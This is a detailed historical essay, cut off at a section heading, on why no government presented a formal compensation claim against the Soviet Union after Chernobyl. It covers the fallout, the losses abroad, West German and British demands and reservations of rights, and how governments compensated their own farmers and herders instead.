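# Why no state claimed compensation from the Soviet Union after Chernobyl

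## The accident, the fallout abroad and the two ways of seeking payment

In April 1986, an explosion and fire at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine, then a Soviet republic, released radioactive material that wind and rain spread over much of Europe. Farmers, reindeer herders and governments well outside the Soviet Union lost money. Some of those governments said that Moscow should pay, and others gave notice that they might ask later. There is no record that any of them presented a formal claim. The episode tests what a state's right to compensation is worth in practice. It also bears on a newer idea, that states developing the most advanced AI could promise in writing to compensate other states for accidents, to reassure those that give up such development themselves.

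### The accident and the late notice

On the night of 25 to 26 April the crew of the plant's fourth reactor were testing how long the turbine would keep producing electricity if the power supply failed. The American law professor Malone writes in the 1987 article *The Chernobyl Accident* that they had turned off the emergency cooling and bypassed the automatic shutdown system. At 1:23 a.m. the power surged. The cooling water flashed into steam, which drove the power higher still, and an explosion blew the reactor apart. The building had no containment structure to hold in the radioactive material, which kept escaping until 6 May. Graphite from the core burned for days during the release, according to *Environmental Consequences of the Chernobyl Accident and their Remediation* (2006), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published for a group of UN bodies and the three worst-hit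 countries.

Officials in Moscow knew of the explosion within hours. Deputy power minister Makukhin reported it to the Communist Party's Central Committee on 26 April in *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986). An official of the institute that designed the reactor later told Western reporters that an investigating commission was at work that same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Set Up on Day of Blast, Soviet Declares*.

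Other countries learned of the accident from their own instruments. On the morning of Monday 28 April, workers at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm, set off the radiation monitors at the gate. The managers suspected a leak at the plant and sent non-essential staff away. *Chernobyl* (1986), a report by Sweden's radiation protection institute, SSI, describes the next few hours. Other Swedish plants and laboratories in Finland and Denmark also reported raised readings. Defence researchers concluded from the mix of radioactive substances on an air filter from Stockholm that a reactor had failed. Weather data showed that the air had come over the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one in the afternoon, the Swedes had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

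A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies that day, and all three told him they had no explanation, according to Schmemann's *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* in the New York Times. At nine that evening, Soviet television carried a four-sentence statement confirming that an accident had damaged a reactor. It gave no date, cause or figure for the release. A week later, the leaders of seven large industrial democracies complained in a statement that the Soviet government had failed to provide prompt and full information (Reagan Library, 1986). The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not address the public on television until 14 May, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

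It is less clear that this silence broke any treaty. Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, said on 28 April that whoever was responsible was ignoring international agreements on warning. But the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes only advisory IAEA guidelines on notification before the accident. States adopted a binding convention on early notification in September 1986, five months after the accident.

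### Where the fallout went

Iodine and caesium caused most of the trouble abroad. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, meaning half of any amount decays in that time, so almost all of it had decayed by the end of the summer. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years. Caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two years, fell with it in about half the quantity. Scientists measure these substances in becquerels, and one becquerel is one atomic decay per second. The reactor released some twenty times as much iodine-131 as caesium-137 by that measure, but the fallout maps show caesium because it is easy to measure and remained in the environment.

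The wind blew in every direction over the first five days. According to calculations in the IAEA report, the earliest release travelled towards Belarus, Lithuania, Sweden and Finland, and the next day's towards Poland and then the south-west. Later releases travelled towards Romania and, in the first days of May, across the Black Sea to Turkey. Where the material landed depended heavily on rain, because a shower falling through the cloud brought down far more of it than dry air did. Two neighbouring valleys could therefore receive very different amounts.

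The IAEA report counts ground as contaminated if it has more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, about ten times the level that nuclear weapons tests had already left across Europe. The following areas are sums of the report's figures.

| Country | Area above 37,000 becquerels per square metre (thousands of km²) |
|---|---|
| Russia | 57.9 |
| Belarus | 46.5 |
| Ukraine | 41.9 |
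| Sweden | 12.0 |
| Finland | 11.5 |
| Austria | 8.6 |
| Norway | 5.2 |
| Bulgaria | 4.8 |
| Switzerland | 1.3 |
| Greece | 1.2 |

Including small patches in Italy and Slovenia, the contaminated area outside the Soviet Union was about 45,000 square kilometres, nearly a quarter of the European total. Contamination there was much less intense than in parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, where it exceeded 1,480,000 becquerels per square metre. The French radiation institute IRSN (2006) puts the upper level in Austria and Scandinavia at 185,000, and SSI found spots of about 200,000 near the Swedish towns of Gävle and Sundsvall.

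West Germany and Britain do not appear in these figures, yet farmers in both countries lost income, so the distribution of fallout is a poor guide to where losses occurred.

### What other countries lost

Milk was the urgent problem, because iodine that settles on grass reaches a cow's milk within about a day of her eating it. In Germany, France and southern Europe the herds were already outdoors when the cloud arrived. In Scandinavia most were still in their winter sheds, and the Swedish authorities told farmers to keep them there until grass samples from the district were clean. SSI thought the resulting losses were limited in most of the country, but in the worst districts farmers ran short of hay and their cows gave less milk. The last district was cleared only on 25 June.

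Fallout landed directly on leafy vegetables, but growers could lose money even when there was little contamination. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western industrial states, describes governments that advised people to wash their greens. The governments expected the advice to do no harm, since most people washed their greens anyway, but shoppers stopped buying them. The agency judged that the growers' losses far outweighed any possible health benefit.

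Caesium caused the slower losses, mainly on poor land. The clay and potassium in ordinary farm soil limit how much caesium plants take up. The peaty soils of uplands and northern forests limit uptake much less, and people use this land for hunting and for grazing sheep and reindeer. Farmers in northern England were soon asking for compensation for lambs they could not sell. In a Nordic study that SSI published in 1996, caesium levels halved every one to two years in cows' milk but took about thirteen years to halve in sheep on undisturbed land.

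Sweden banned the sale of meat with more than 300 becquerels of caesium-137 per kilogram. This was an intervention level, the measured contamination at which an authority restricts food or takes other protective steps. By August 1986 SSI had peak readings of about 5,000 in hare, 8,000 in venison and 16,000 in woodcock, mostly from animals killed by traffic. Reindeer were at greater risk of contamination than these animals because they live largely on lichen, which retains caesium well. Many from the contaminated districts measured above 10,000, and SSI expected that the Sami herders, whose main livelihood was reindeer, would have to discard a sizeable number of carcasses that autumn.

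Each authority set its own intervention level, which determined how much food had to be discarded. The European Community's import limit was 600 becquerels per kilogram for most foods and 370 for milk products. Sweden's limit for venison was lower, so meat measuring 500 could not be sold there but was acceptable at the Community's border. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concedes that countries sometimes seemed to compete to set the strictest standard. Any state seeking compensation would have had to explain why the Soviet Union should pay for losses based on the stricter limit.

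Some of the losses were less direct. The Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe in May 1986, and Malone reports that its ban on Polish food cost Poland a million dollars in that month alone. SSI counted the fall in foreign tourism among Sweden's major economic losses and blamed it on exaggerated reports in other countries. Chernobyl had in some sense caused the losses of a hotel keeper with empty rooms, but it would have been hard to persuade a court to award compensation for such an indirect loss.

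### Suing the operator and claiming against the state

A farmer who has poured away her milk can try to recover the money by suing the plant's operator in a national court. This route relies on civil liability, the operator's duty to pay the people it harms. Malone lists an Italian farmer who tried something similar within two weeks of the explosion, suing the Soviet Union for 730 dollars in an Italian court, and a Belgian who announced a suit for 1,500 dollars. Suing the Soviet Union made sense because the state owned the plant, but courts are often unwilling to try a foreign state. The treaties that make it easier to sue nuclear operators did not bind the Soviet Union.

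The alternative is for her government to act. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state that breaches international law must make good the damage, and another state may formally demand reparation through an interstate claim. The claim can cover the government's own costs, such as monitoring, as well as its citizens' losses. The standard example is the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a smelter in Canada damaged forests in the state of Washington. The United States government took up the matter, and the two countries signed a treaty that sent it to arbitrators. Their final decision, in 1941, held Canada responsible. The arbitrators wrote that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious and clearly proven injury by fumes in another state. They awarded money for the damaged forests but nothing for the mere fact that fumes had crossed the border.

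In a civil suit the farmer decides whether to sue and when to settle, but an interstate claim belongs to the government. International law does not oblige the government to bring one, however strong the case. Farmers in Italy and Austria could do little more than urge their governments to take legal action, as they were doing by 9 May 1986.

What a claimant must prove depends on the standard of liability. Strict liability is a duty to pay for damage whether or not anyone was at fault. If a dam bursts and floods the field below, an owner under strict liability pays for the crop even if the engineers did everything properly. Due diligence is only a duty to take reasonable care. If a chemical tank leaks into a river that flows across a border, the state has met this duty if it inspected the tank and enforced its safety rules, and the farmers downstream bear their own loss. It has breached the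 duty if it ignored its inspectors' warnings. Civil liability for nuclear accidents is usually strict, but the standard for claims between states is much more open to argument. A strict rule would have been easier for a government considering a claim over Chernobyl, because the government would have had to prove only the damage and its cause.

Even on the harder standard, a claimant would have had some evidence. Malone writes that the Soviet Union acknowledged negligence in running the reactor. Soviet leaders also heard a more damaging account in private, which foreign governments could not have quoted in 1986. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), a collection of declassified documents, describes the meeting of 3 July 1986 at which the head of the investigating commission told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the reactor type was dangerous by design as well as badly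 operated.

Moscow's two days of silence might have supported a separate complaint. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for damage to two British warships that struck mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known of the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. The parallel is fair only for the harm that a warning would have prevented. With earlier notice, farmers might have kept some cows indoors, but caesium would still have fallen on the hills.

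Governments can also put off the decision by reserving their rights, which means giving notice that they may claim later. A reservation is not itself a claim, but it makes it harder for the other state to argue afterwards that the matter was dropped. A public demand is not a claim either. A minister who tells reporters that the Soviet Union ought to pay has not formally called on the Soviet government for reparation.

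Malone thought the Soviet Union was "certainly responsible" under international law, but that recovery was uncertain and enforcement close to impossible. By the time of Malone's article, the West German government had demanded payment, and British and Swedish officials had considered seeking it. The governments that lost money made demands and reserved their rights, but no formal claim followed.

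## What governments demanded, reserved and dropped

Nearly all the known demands on the Soviet Union date from the first eleven weeks after the explosion. An Italian farmer had gone to court by 7 May 1986, and the latest entry in Malone's list of claims and threatened claims is from 12 July. By then, no foreign government had a full account of why the reactor had exploded. Soviet experts gave one in Vienna at the end of August, according to a West German government report to parliament (Bundesregierung 1986).

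Britain has the clearest record of what a government did next, because members of Parliament kept asking about compensation for ten years and ministers had to answer in writing.

### Britain's reservation of rights

On 30 June 1986, when farmers in northern England could not sell their lambs, the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, said that the government was considering seeking compensation, though it worried that this would invite Scandinavian claims over British acid rain. The next day an MP asked the Foreign Office whether it would make a claim. Lynda Chalker, one of its ministers, replied in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, that the government was studying a possible claim on its own behalf or on behalf of its nationals. It intended "in any case" to reserve its rights, which it could safely promise before finishing the study.

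Vsevolod Murakhovsky, who chaired the Soviet state committee for farming, was visiting Britain that month, and Jopling raised the farmers' losses with him. Jopling reported on 11 July that the Foreign Secretary had told Murakhovsky that Britain would wish to reserve its right to compensation (Hansard, 1986). Other ministers dated the formal notice to 10 July. The Foreign Secretary may have given the notice in that conversation, or the conversation may only have accompanied it.

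Timothy Renton of the Foreign Office said on 21 July that Britain had reserved its right to claim for any losses that the government or its citizens suffered (Hansard 1986). It would present a formal claim, "should we decide to make one", only after it had assessed the nature and full extent of the damage. The Welsh MP Dafydd Elis Thomas had asked what negotiations had taken place and which ones the government had arranged, but Renton mentioned none in his answer.

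There was good reason to wait for an assessment, because caesium would stay in upland grazing for years and a claim in July 1986 would have missed much of the loss. But the condition also let the government wait as long as it liked. Stars and Stripes (1987), the American forces' newspaper, reported in April of that year that a few areas of Europe still banned livestock movements. Nobody could put a final figure on the damage while such bans lasted.

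Thomas asked again in 1989, this time about what compensation Britain had sought from the Soviet Union to offset its payments to farmers. Timothy Sainsbury replied on 31 October that the position had not changed since Renton's answer to Thomas three years earlier (Hansard, 1989). Officially, then, Britain still had a claim in reserve and had not decided whether to make it.

By April 1991 the government had a different explanation. Paul Flynn, another MP, asked the Prime Minister what compensation Britain had received for farmers and tourist businesses in Scotland, Cumbria, Northern Ireland and North Wales. John Major replied that it had received none and that the Soviet Union did not belong to the international conventions on liability for nuclear damage (Hansard, 1991). He did not mention the reservation or the assessment. Major was right about the conventions, but they mainly govern suits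 against plant operators, so the Soviet Union's absence from them did not explain why Britain had made no claim of its own.

The Soviet Union broke up that December. The last answer came on 24 January 1996, when Jopling, an MP who had long since left the government, asked what approaches Britain had made to the governments of the former Soviet Union under the polluter-pays principle. Sir Nicholas Bonsor of the Foreign Office replied in Hansard (1996) that Britain had given notice on 10 July 1986 and had then concluded that it was "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims". Britain could not base a claim on the liability conventions either. Russia and Ukraine were considering joining one of them, the Vienna convention on civil liability for nuclear damage, but this would not help with a past accident. Bonsor pointed instead to international work on a better liability regime,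 which he expected a nuclear safety summit in Moscow to discuss that April.

Bonsor's statement is the nearest thing to an official explanation of why Britain never claimed. He doubted that the Soviet Union would pay, but he did not concede that it had owed nothing. He also did not say when ministers reached this conclusion. Because he was talking about what to expect of the Soviet Union, they presumably reached it before the country dissolved at the end of 1991. They may have reached it much earlier and kept telling Parliament that the claim was in reserve.

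Bonsor also did not mention any approach to Russia or Ukraine, although Jopling had asked about the successor governments. On this evidence, Britain's attempt to recover its losses consisted of one notice in July 1986 and related conversations. None of the six answers mentions a Soviet reply.

### West Germany's demand and the Soviet replies

West Germany went further in public. In early May, German newspapers warned that farmers might lose billions and that the government in Bonn might ask Moscow for compensation, according to the *German Media Reaction Report*, an American press summary. In a speech to parliament on 14 May, Chancellor Helmut Kohl called the Soviet information blockade irresponsible and complained that West Germany still did not know what had really happened at the plant (Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 10/215*, 1986). He also renewed an offer of medical and technical help.

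By 20 May 1986, Kohl had demanded compensation and the Soviet Union had refused. Küppers (1986) reported the refusal in the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung under the headline *Sowjetunion nennt Kohls Forderung unverschämt* ("Soviet Union calls Kohl's demand insolent"). According to the subheading, Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, had recalled the suffering of the war.

Malone explains the demand, citing a news agency report of 23 May. West German law obliged the government to compensate its own farmers, so Bonn thought the Soviet Union should pay for the damage. This argument was probably more persuasive to German taxpayers than it would have been to a court, because the duty to pay came from a German statute and Moscow could answer that it had no say in how generously Bonn treated its farmers.

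Soviet officials had been disputing the seriousness of the accident since the start of the month. Radio Moscow described the damage at the reactor as "insignificant". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets*, the Kremlin maintained that much of the concern abroad was misplaced and blamed deliberate falsification by some Western governments and news media. If that were true, farmers who had thrown away safe lettuces had lost money because of Western alarm, and Moscow owed them nothing.

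The argument was self-serving, but the West German government's November report to parliament gave it some support. In it, the government expected no detectable harm to health in the country and attributed the heavy losses in farming and trade to precautionary measures.

Pravda's reference to the war was a reply suited to a German chancellor who asked Moscow for damages, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and killed millions of its people. It would have made little sense as a reply to neutral Sweden, or to Britain, which had been a Soviet ally.

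On 4 May, before the Soviet Union flatly refused to pay, lawyers discussed compensation in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*. They thought that other countries had a slim chance of recovering money, but that the Kremlin might agree to pay something to improve its image.

Moscow eventually offered information. Sixty-two states sent experts to the August meeting in Vienna, where the Soviet side presented a long written report and explained it in detail. According to the report, the accident became so catastrophic because the staff had brought the reactor into a state that the rules did not permit. The Soviet Union was by then fairly open with foreign experts about its operators' mistakes, but it still would not accept that it owed anyone money.

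On 12 November 1986 the West German government sent its report to the Bundestag, with two sentences on claims against the Soviet Union. The government said that international bodies, with West German participation, were examining whether any claims existed under international law, how far they extended and how to enforce them. It added that the Soviet Union refused to recognise such claims and that no international tribunal could hear them without Soviet consent. The government was therefore putting more of its effort into improving the international liability system, which it wanted to extend to states outside the existing treaties.

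Neither obstacle concerns proof of fault. Elsewhere in the report, the government treats serious operating errors as an established, decisive cause of the accident. Its case on fault was stronger in November than in May, but by November it was asking for less.

The change had begun in September, at a special conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna that 94 states attended. The West German delegation argued that whoever causes damage should pay for it, and that states should develop a worldwide liability system. Several other governments agreed. In half a year, Kohl's demand for money had become a proposal about who should pay after the next accident. But the two conventions the conference adopted covered early notification and emergency assistance, and the liability proposals went to the agency's governors for further work.

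The West German and British governments both thought that the Soviet Union would not pay, and turned to improving the rules for the future. The West German government told its parliament this within seven months of the accident, but the British Parliament did not hear it stated plainly until 1996.

### Sweden, the European Parliament and other governments

Sweden had the largest contaminated area outside the Soviet Union. Its officials looked into suing Moscow for damages, but by 23 May they were saying that they probably could not. Malone reports no Swedish demand for payment and no reservation of rights. If Malone's account is complete, Sweden gave up the idea of claiming compensation faster than any other government known to have considered it.

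The European Parliament called on 15 May for the Soviet Union to compensate Western European farmers. As an assembly of the European Community, the Parliament did not conduct the member states' foreign relations, so it could urge payment but had no claim of its own. Its call left out Eastern European farmers, some of whom had lost money because the Community had stopped buying their produce. Stars and Stripes put the cost of refused imports at about 50 million dollars each for Poland and Hungary, and somewhat less for Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.

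All four countries were Soviet allies, which made a public demand on the Soviet Union unlikely. A Polish claim would also have been harder to make because the immediate cause of the lost sales was a decision by the importing countries, so Poland might have had as much reason to complain to the European Community as to the Soviet Union.

In Italy and Austria, the pressure for a suit came from farmers. The Italians put their losses at $3.3 million a day in May. By late June the Austrians were also asking their own government for nearly $5.5 million because, they said, it had failed to enforce its controls on vegetable sales. In the Netherlands, an insurance company hired a legal institute in The Hague to find out whether a suit was possible under Dutch, Soviet or international law.

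Malone lists no demand by the Austrian, Italian, Dutch, Norwegian or Polish government. This is weak evidence that they made none, because the list comes from press reports of the first few months, which could easily have left out a note between foreign ministries. A complaint from Warsaw would probably have gone through Communist Party channels and never reached a Western reporter.

### The small claims

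The Italian farmer who sued for 730 dollars and the Belgian who threatened to sue for 1,500 made the smallest claims and the most exact ones. *Actions by One State Against Another for Transboundary Pollution* (Clarke, Glos and colleagues, 1990), a survey for the Law Library of Congress, found no Belgian statute that entitled a person to seek redress from a foreign country. After an accident abroad, the Belgian government would have to negotiate with the other state or use an established procedure such as arbitration.

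The third bill came from Oregon, on the west coast of the United States. Small amounts of radiation had crossed the Pacific by 6 May and spread over much of the country, and Oregon had tested its air, water and vegetables. On 12 July the state announced that it would bill the Soviet Union 73,000 dollars for the tests.

Oregon's demand was in some ways more specific than Kohl's, because it named a sum for a definite piece of work. But Oregon, as a US state, could not bring an interstate claim. The federal government would have had to take up the bill with Moscow, and Malone does not report that it did.

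The three demands total 75,230 dollars, and Malone lists no amount for any other demand. The West German government estimated in May that its damage might run into the billions, but there is no sign that it ever sent Moscow a bill.

### Which of these steps was a claim

No state is known to have presented a formal claim against the Soviet Union, but West Germany asked for compensation and Britain formally kept open the possibility of asking. The table shows the furthest step each government or public body is known to have taken.

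| Government or body | Furthest known step | Class |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Kohl's demand, by 20 May 1986 | Public demand |
| Britain | Notice to the Soviet government, 10 July 1986 | Reservation of rights |
| Sweden | Study of a possible suit, May 1986 | Internal study only |
| Austria | Farmers urged the government to sue | No government step known |
| Italy | Farmers urged the government to sue | No government step known |
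| Netherlands | An insurer's legal inquiry | No government step known |
| Norway | None | No government step known |
| Poland | None | No government step known |
| European Parliament | Call for payment to farmers, 15 May 1986 | Public demand, by a body that is not a state |
| Oregon | Announcement of a 73,000 dollar bill, 12 July 1986 | Public demand, by part of a state |

West Germany is the hardest case to classify. Kohl's demand evidently reached Moscow, since Moscow rejected it. If a West German diplomat had delivered it in writing, with a legal ground and a request for reparation, it would have been very close to a formal claim. That is unlikely, because six months later, in its November 1986 report, the government told parliament that whether any claim existed was still under examination. The report does not rule out a later claim, but by then the government had said its main effort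 lay elsewhere.

For Britain the evidence is firmer. Jopling asked in 1996 what approaches the government had made, and Bonsor could point only to the reservation.

Evidence about the remaining states is indirect. In July 1990, Clarke and colleagues finished a survey of legal action by one government against another over pollution. Their summary mentions no pending claim over Chernobyl, although a claim against Moscow would have been an obvious example. They describe such litigation as having barely begun, and in a footnote they call it doubtful that the Soviet Union would ever reimburse any foreign state for the accident.

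## How governments paid their own citizens instead

By 20 May 1986 Moscow had refused Kohl's demand for compensation. On 21 May a senior official at the West German interior ministry signed the rules under which the government would pay farmers itself. Ministries in Bonn had been drafting the rules since 12 May, so they were evidently not counting on Soviet money.

### From a farmer's loss to a federal payment

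Section 38 of West Germany's Atomic Energy Act already covered damage in Germany from a nuclear accident abroad. Victims could claim from the federal government if neither the foreign operator nor the state where the plant stood would pay them, as the nuclear lawyer Norbert Pelzer explains in *Nuclear Accidents* (2016). The total for one accident could not exceed a billion marks. In *Haftungsproblematik bei Reaktorunfällen* (July 1986), the federal government told the Greens in parliament that only Switzerland had a comparable rule.

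The German ministry did not require farmers to first prove in a Soviet court that nobody there would pay, though a strict reading of the law might have required it. Its guidelines of 21 May placed primary liability on the operator of the plant, but did not encourage victims to pursue a claim against the operator because of the "exceptional difficulties". The text is in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Indemnification of Damage in the Event of a Nuclear Accident* (2003), the proceedings of a workshop at which German officials described the scheme.

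The next difficulty was that most farmers had lost money by following advice. On 2 May the government's Radiation Protection Commission had recommended keeping dairy cows off fresh fodder for several days, and on 7 May it advised the public to avoid fresh leafy vegetables. A farmer who kept the herd indoors had to pay for extra feed, but the fallout had not damaged anything the farmer owned. The ministry decided in the farmers' favour and treated losses from official recommendations as losses from the accident.

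The ministry used flat rates so that it could pay quickly. Dairy farmers received 15 pfennigs for each litre of milk produced while their cows ate only stored feed, and half that if the cows spent a few hours a day outside. A farm producing 100 litres a day that kept its herd in for twelve days would have received 180 marks. Growers of lettuce, spinach and a few other leafy crops received a fixed sum per square metre once local officials had certified that the crop was destroyed.

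The work fell to the Federal Office of Administration in Cologne, which handles tasks that belong to no other federal agency. Werner Eich, a head of division there, told the workshop that some of his colleagues were very surprised to learn they were responsible. The office printed a million forms and sent the milk forms to 916 dairies, which filled in each supplier's deliveries and bank details. The first completed forms arrived on 28 May, and the first growers received their money around 5 June.

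By 10 September the office had processed 301,811 applications, nearly all it had received. In the first year it rejected only about 4,500 of roughly 313,000 applications, and 116 applicants took it to court.

Section 38 did not cover growers of celery, radishes, rhubarb and ten other vegetables who had lost sales in the general slump, so in June two ministries issued separate guidelines for paying them. The payments were ex gratia, meaning that the government admitted no legal duty to make them. One vegetable seller received 523.91 marks, of which 351.54 was for white radishes.

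A third scheme followed in August for other businesses in danger of closing, such as travel agents and vegetable importers. The Länder, West Germany's federal states, ran it and paid a third of its cost.

### Two totals for West Germany

At the workshop, Eich said his office had ordered payments of about 280 million marks. Pelzer, who was in the German delegation, put the total at almost half a billion. He thought about 250 million had been paid under Section 38 and another 250 million without any legal obligation.

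The two figures cover different schemes. The West German government's November 1986 report to parliament lists payments up to October, and its first two items add up to exactly the 280 million that Eich gives.

| Scheme | Million marks | Legal duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Section 38 | 209 | Yes |
| Other vegetables | 71 | No |
| General hardship scheme, federal share | 125 | No |
| General hardship scheme, Länder share (inferred) | 62.5 | No |
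| Total | 467.5 | |

Eich counted only what his own office paid, and the Länder ran the hardship scheme. The report gives only the federal contribution to that scheme, which was two-thirds of the cost. The Länder's third would have been 62.5 million, which brings the total close to Pelzer's. His even split looks like rounding, because on these figures the ex gratia part was larger, at about 258 million.

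The federal government made the 125 million available, but the Länder may not have spent all of it. Eich's office continued to pay late claims, and a year after the accident its payments had reached about 291 million.

Running the schemes cost money too. Pelzer cited an insurance industry estimate of 500 marks to handle one claim, which comes to 150 million marks for 300,000 claims. That would be more than half of what Eich's office paid out, an average of about 930 marks per claim. The estimate may be too high for a scheme in which dairies filled in many of the forms and a computer worked out the payments. Eich's office managed with about thirty officers plus typists and clerks. But Länder officials also had to check farms and certify destroyed crops, and Eich had no figure for the total administrative cost.

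These costs were not a heavy burden on West Germany, whose gross national product in 1986 was roughly 1.9 trillion marks. Compensation of 467.5 million marks was about 0.025 per cent of that, or less than eight marks per resident. Adding Pelzer's 150 million for administration raises the share to about 0.03 per cent.

Some growers, however, had lost their whole spring crop and were close to bankruptcy. Paul Gray, a European Commission official, describes the same pattern across Western Europe in Segerståhl's *Chernobyl: A Policy Response Study* (1991). The food lost was a tiny part of the annual supply, but the farmers and traders directly involved suffered heavy losses. A government can cover such losses fairly easily, because a sum that would ruin a grower is hardly noticeable when spread over all taxpayers.

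Farmers in East Germany were less fortunate. Eich said that none of them received compensation for their losses under the scheme, even after reunification.

One part of the West German scheme never closed, because wild boar and deer still take in caesium with their food. Hunters who shoot an animal with more than 600 becquerels per kilogram can claim a fixed sum if the carcass is destroyed. In 2001 the sum was 400 marks for an adult boar and 130 for a roe deer. These payments totalled only 150,790 marks from 1995 to November 2001, though the annual amount rose over the period. When the British delegate asked Eich whether there would be enough money for another decade, Eich replied that nobody had looked into it because "we simply work from day to day". The Federal Office of Administration's *Ausgleichszahlung nach § 38 Abs. 2 Atomgesetz*, a guide for applicants, shows that hunters could still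 apply in July 2025.

### Twenty-six years of sheep controls in Britain

Britain's largest problem was sheep grazing in the uplands. On 20 June 1986 the agriculture ministry restricted the sale, movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of North Wales and Cumbria, and Scotland followed four days later. The UK government gives the number of farms affected in a 2012 impact assessment, written when it was ending the controls.

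| | Farms restricted at first | Farms under full restrictions, end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | 5,100 | 299 |
| Scotland | 2,900 | 0 |
| England | 1,670 | 8 |
| Northern Ireland (from 1987) | 122 | 0 |
| Total | 9,792 | 307 |

These farms had almost 4.3 million sheep at the start. A farmer who wanted to sell some had to call in inspectors, who held a detector against each animal. Sheep below 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram could go to market. Inspectors marked the rest with indelible paint, and nobody could sell those for slaughter for at least three months. The delay worked because sheep lose caesium quickly on clean pasture, where the level in a lamb halves in ten to twelve days.

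Farmers could still sell marked sheep to lowland farms for fattening, but at a lower price. According to Gray, the government paid them the difference between that and the normal slaughter price. By the end of 1988 this had cost about 8.5 million dollars, or roughly five million pounds. Brady (1998), citing a parliamentary answer, reported in *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m* that the Welsh payments alone had passed 8.9 million pounds by April 1998. Those twelve years of payments came to well under a tenth of the West German total.

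In later years farmers also received a payment for each sheep, to cover gathering and holding the flock for inspection. The payment was £1.30 per sheep in 2010. That year The Independent interviewed David Ellwood, a Cumbrian farmer still under restrictions that officials had told him in 1986 would last a week.

The Food Standards Agency (2012) reviewed the controls and found that the risk to consumers was now very low. The Welsh health minister, Griffiths (2012), told the assembly in Cardiff on 22 March 2012 that the agency's board had agreed two days earlier to lift the controls. The last restrictions ended on 31 May.

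The impact assessment estimated that ending the controls would save the government 6.2 million pounds over the next ten years, including 3.35 million in payments to farmers. Farmers would save time worth only about 750,000 pounds, so by these figures they were better off with the controls. Ellwood might have disagreed, since he could not take his animals to auction as other farmers did. But the farmers' apparent gain helps to explain why 26 years of restrictions did not produce a louder campaign to make somebody else pay.

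### Reindeer herders in Sweden and Norway

Sweden had no equivalent of Section 38. At the 2001 workshop the Swedish delegate, Hakan Rustand, said there had been no legal ground for compensation because Sweden and the Soviet Union were not parties to the same treaty on nuclear damage. The Swedish government decided to pay anyway. People who could prove a loss applied to the agricultural authorities, and most were reindeer herders or farmers in the far north.

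Rustand remembered the sum as 50 million kronor but said there might have been more. In April 1989, Swedish television put the accident's whole cost to the country at 400 million kronor. The two figures are compatible, since a national cost can include expenses that nobody compensated, such as monitoring and lost trade. Neither is very reliable, though. Rustand, a delegate, was recalling the sum after fifteen years, and Segerståhl warns that such national estimates could vary tenfold depending on their assumptions. Rustand believed that the payments to herders had ended by 2001.

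Norway also compensated its Sami herders. In November 1986 it raised the limit on radioactivity in reindeer meat from 600 to 6,000 becquerels per kilogram, which let herders sell many animals that the state would otherwise have had to pay for. Twenty-five years later, herders in the worst-affected districts were still testing their reindeer for radioactivity and giving some of them clean feed before slaughter.

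### What payment at home did to a claim on Moscow

In May 1986 West German growers urgently wanted compensation, and the Soviet Union was an obvious party to seek it from. By September, their own government had paid most of those who had applied. The few who were dissatisfied sued the Federal Office of Administration in Cologne, which was much easier than suing the Chernobyl plant.

It is hard to tell how far these payments explain Bonn's silence. Kohl made his demand before the first grower received any money, and no later public demand is known, so the payments may have reduced the pressure on the government to seek compensation. But the Soviet refusal came in the same weeks and would have discouraged the government anyway.

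In Britain the payments also created some pressure to claim from the Soviet Union. They went on for so long that MPs had a reason to keep asking about recovering the money, as Dafydd Elis Thomas did in 1989. Still, ministers could answer an occasional written question more easily than they could have put off thousands of unpaid sheep farmers.

The payments shifted the loss from the farmers to the state. They also left West Germany with unusually good records of it, because for each milk or vegetable claim the office had a form stating the quantity or area and a certificate from a local authority. The government could have started from those files if it had wanted to claim compensation from the Soviet Union, although whether such payments count as recoverable damage is a separate question.

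The West German government had also taken one step towards recovering its payments. Under the guidelines of 21 May, when it compensated a victim, it took over the victim's claim against whoever had caused the damage, up to the amount it had paid. Motor insurers do much the same when they pay for a customer's repairs and then pursue the other driver. By October 1986 the government had paid 209 million marks on these terms.

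Under the June guidelines for other vegetables, growers did not transfer their claims to the government. To get the money, they had to give up any claim against German public authorities over the same losses. This protected the government from growers who might have blamed its advice for the collapse in sales, but it gave Bonn no claim to pursue against the Soviet Union.

The British, Swedish and Norwegian payments are not known to have involved a transfer like West Germany's. Britain did not need a transfer from each farmer to keep an interstate claim open, because its notice of July 1986 already covered its citizens' losses.

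There is no sign that the West German government ever sued the plant's operator over the claims it had taken over from farmers. The November report to parliament discusses only claims under international law.

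## The legal rule and the missing court

The claims the West German government took over from its farmers were civil claims, mainly against the plant's operator. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 made such claims easier in some countries. Neither bound the Soviet Union, as John Major told Parliament in 1991. But foreign farmers would have gained little even if the Soviet Union had joined either one.

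### What the nuclear liability treaties offered

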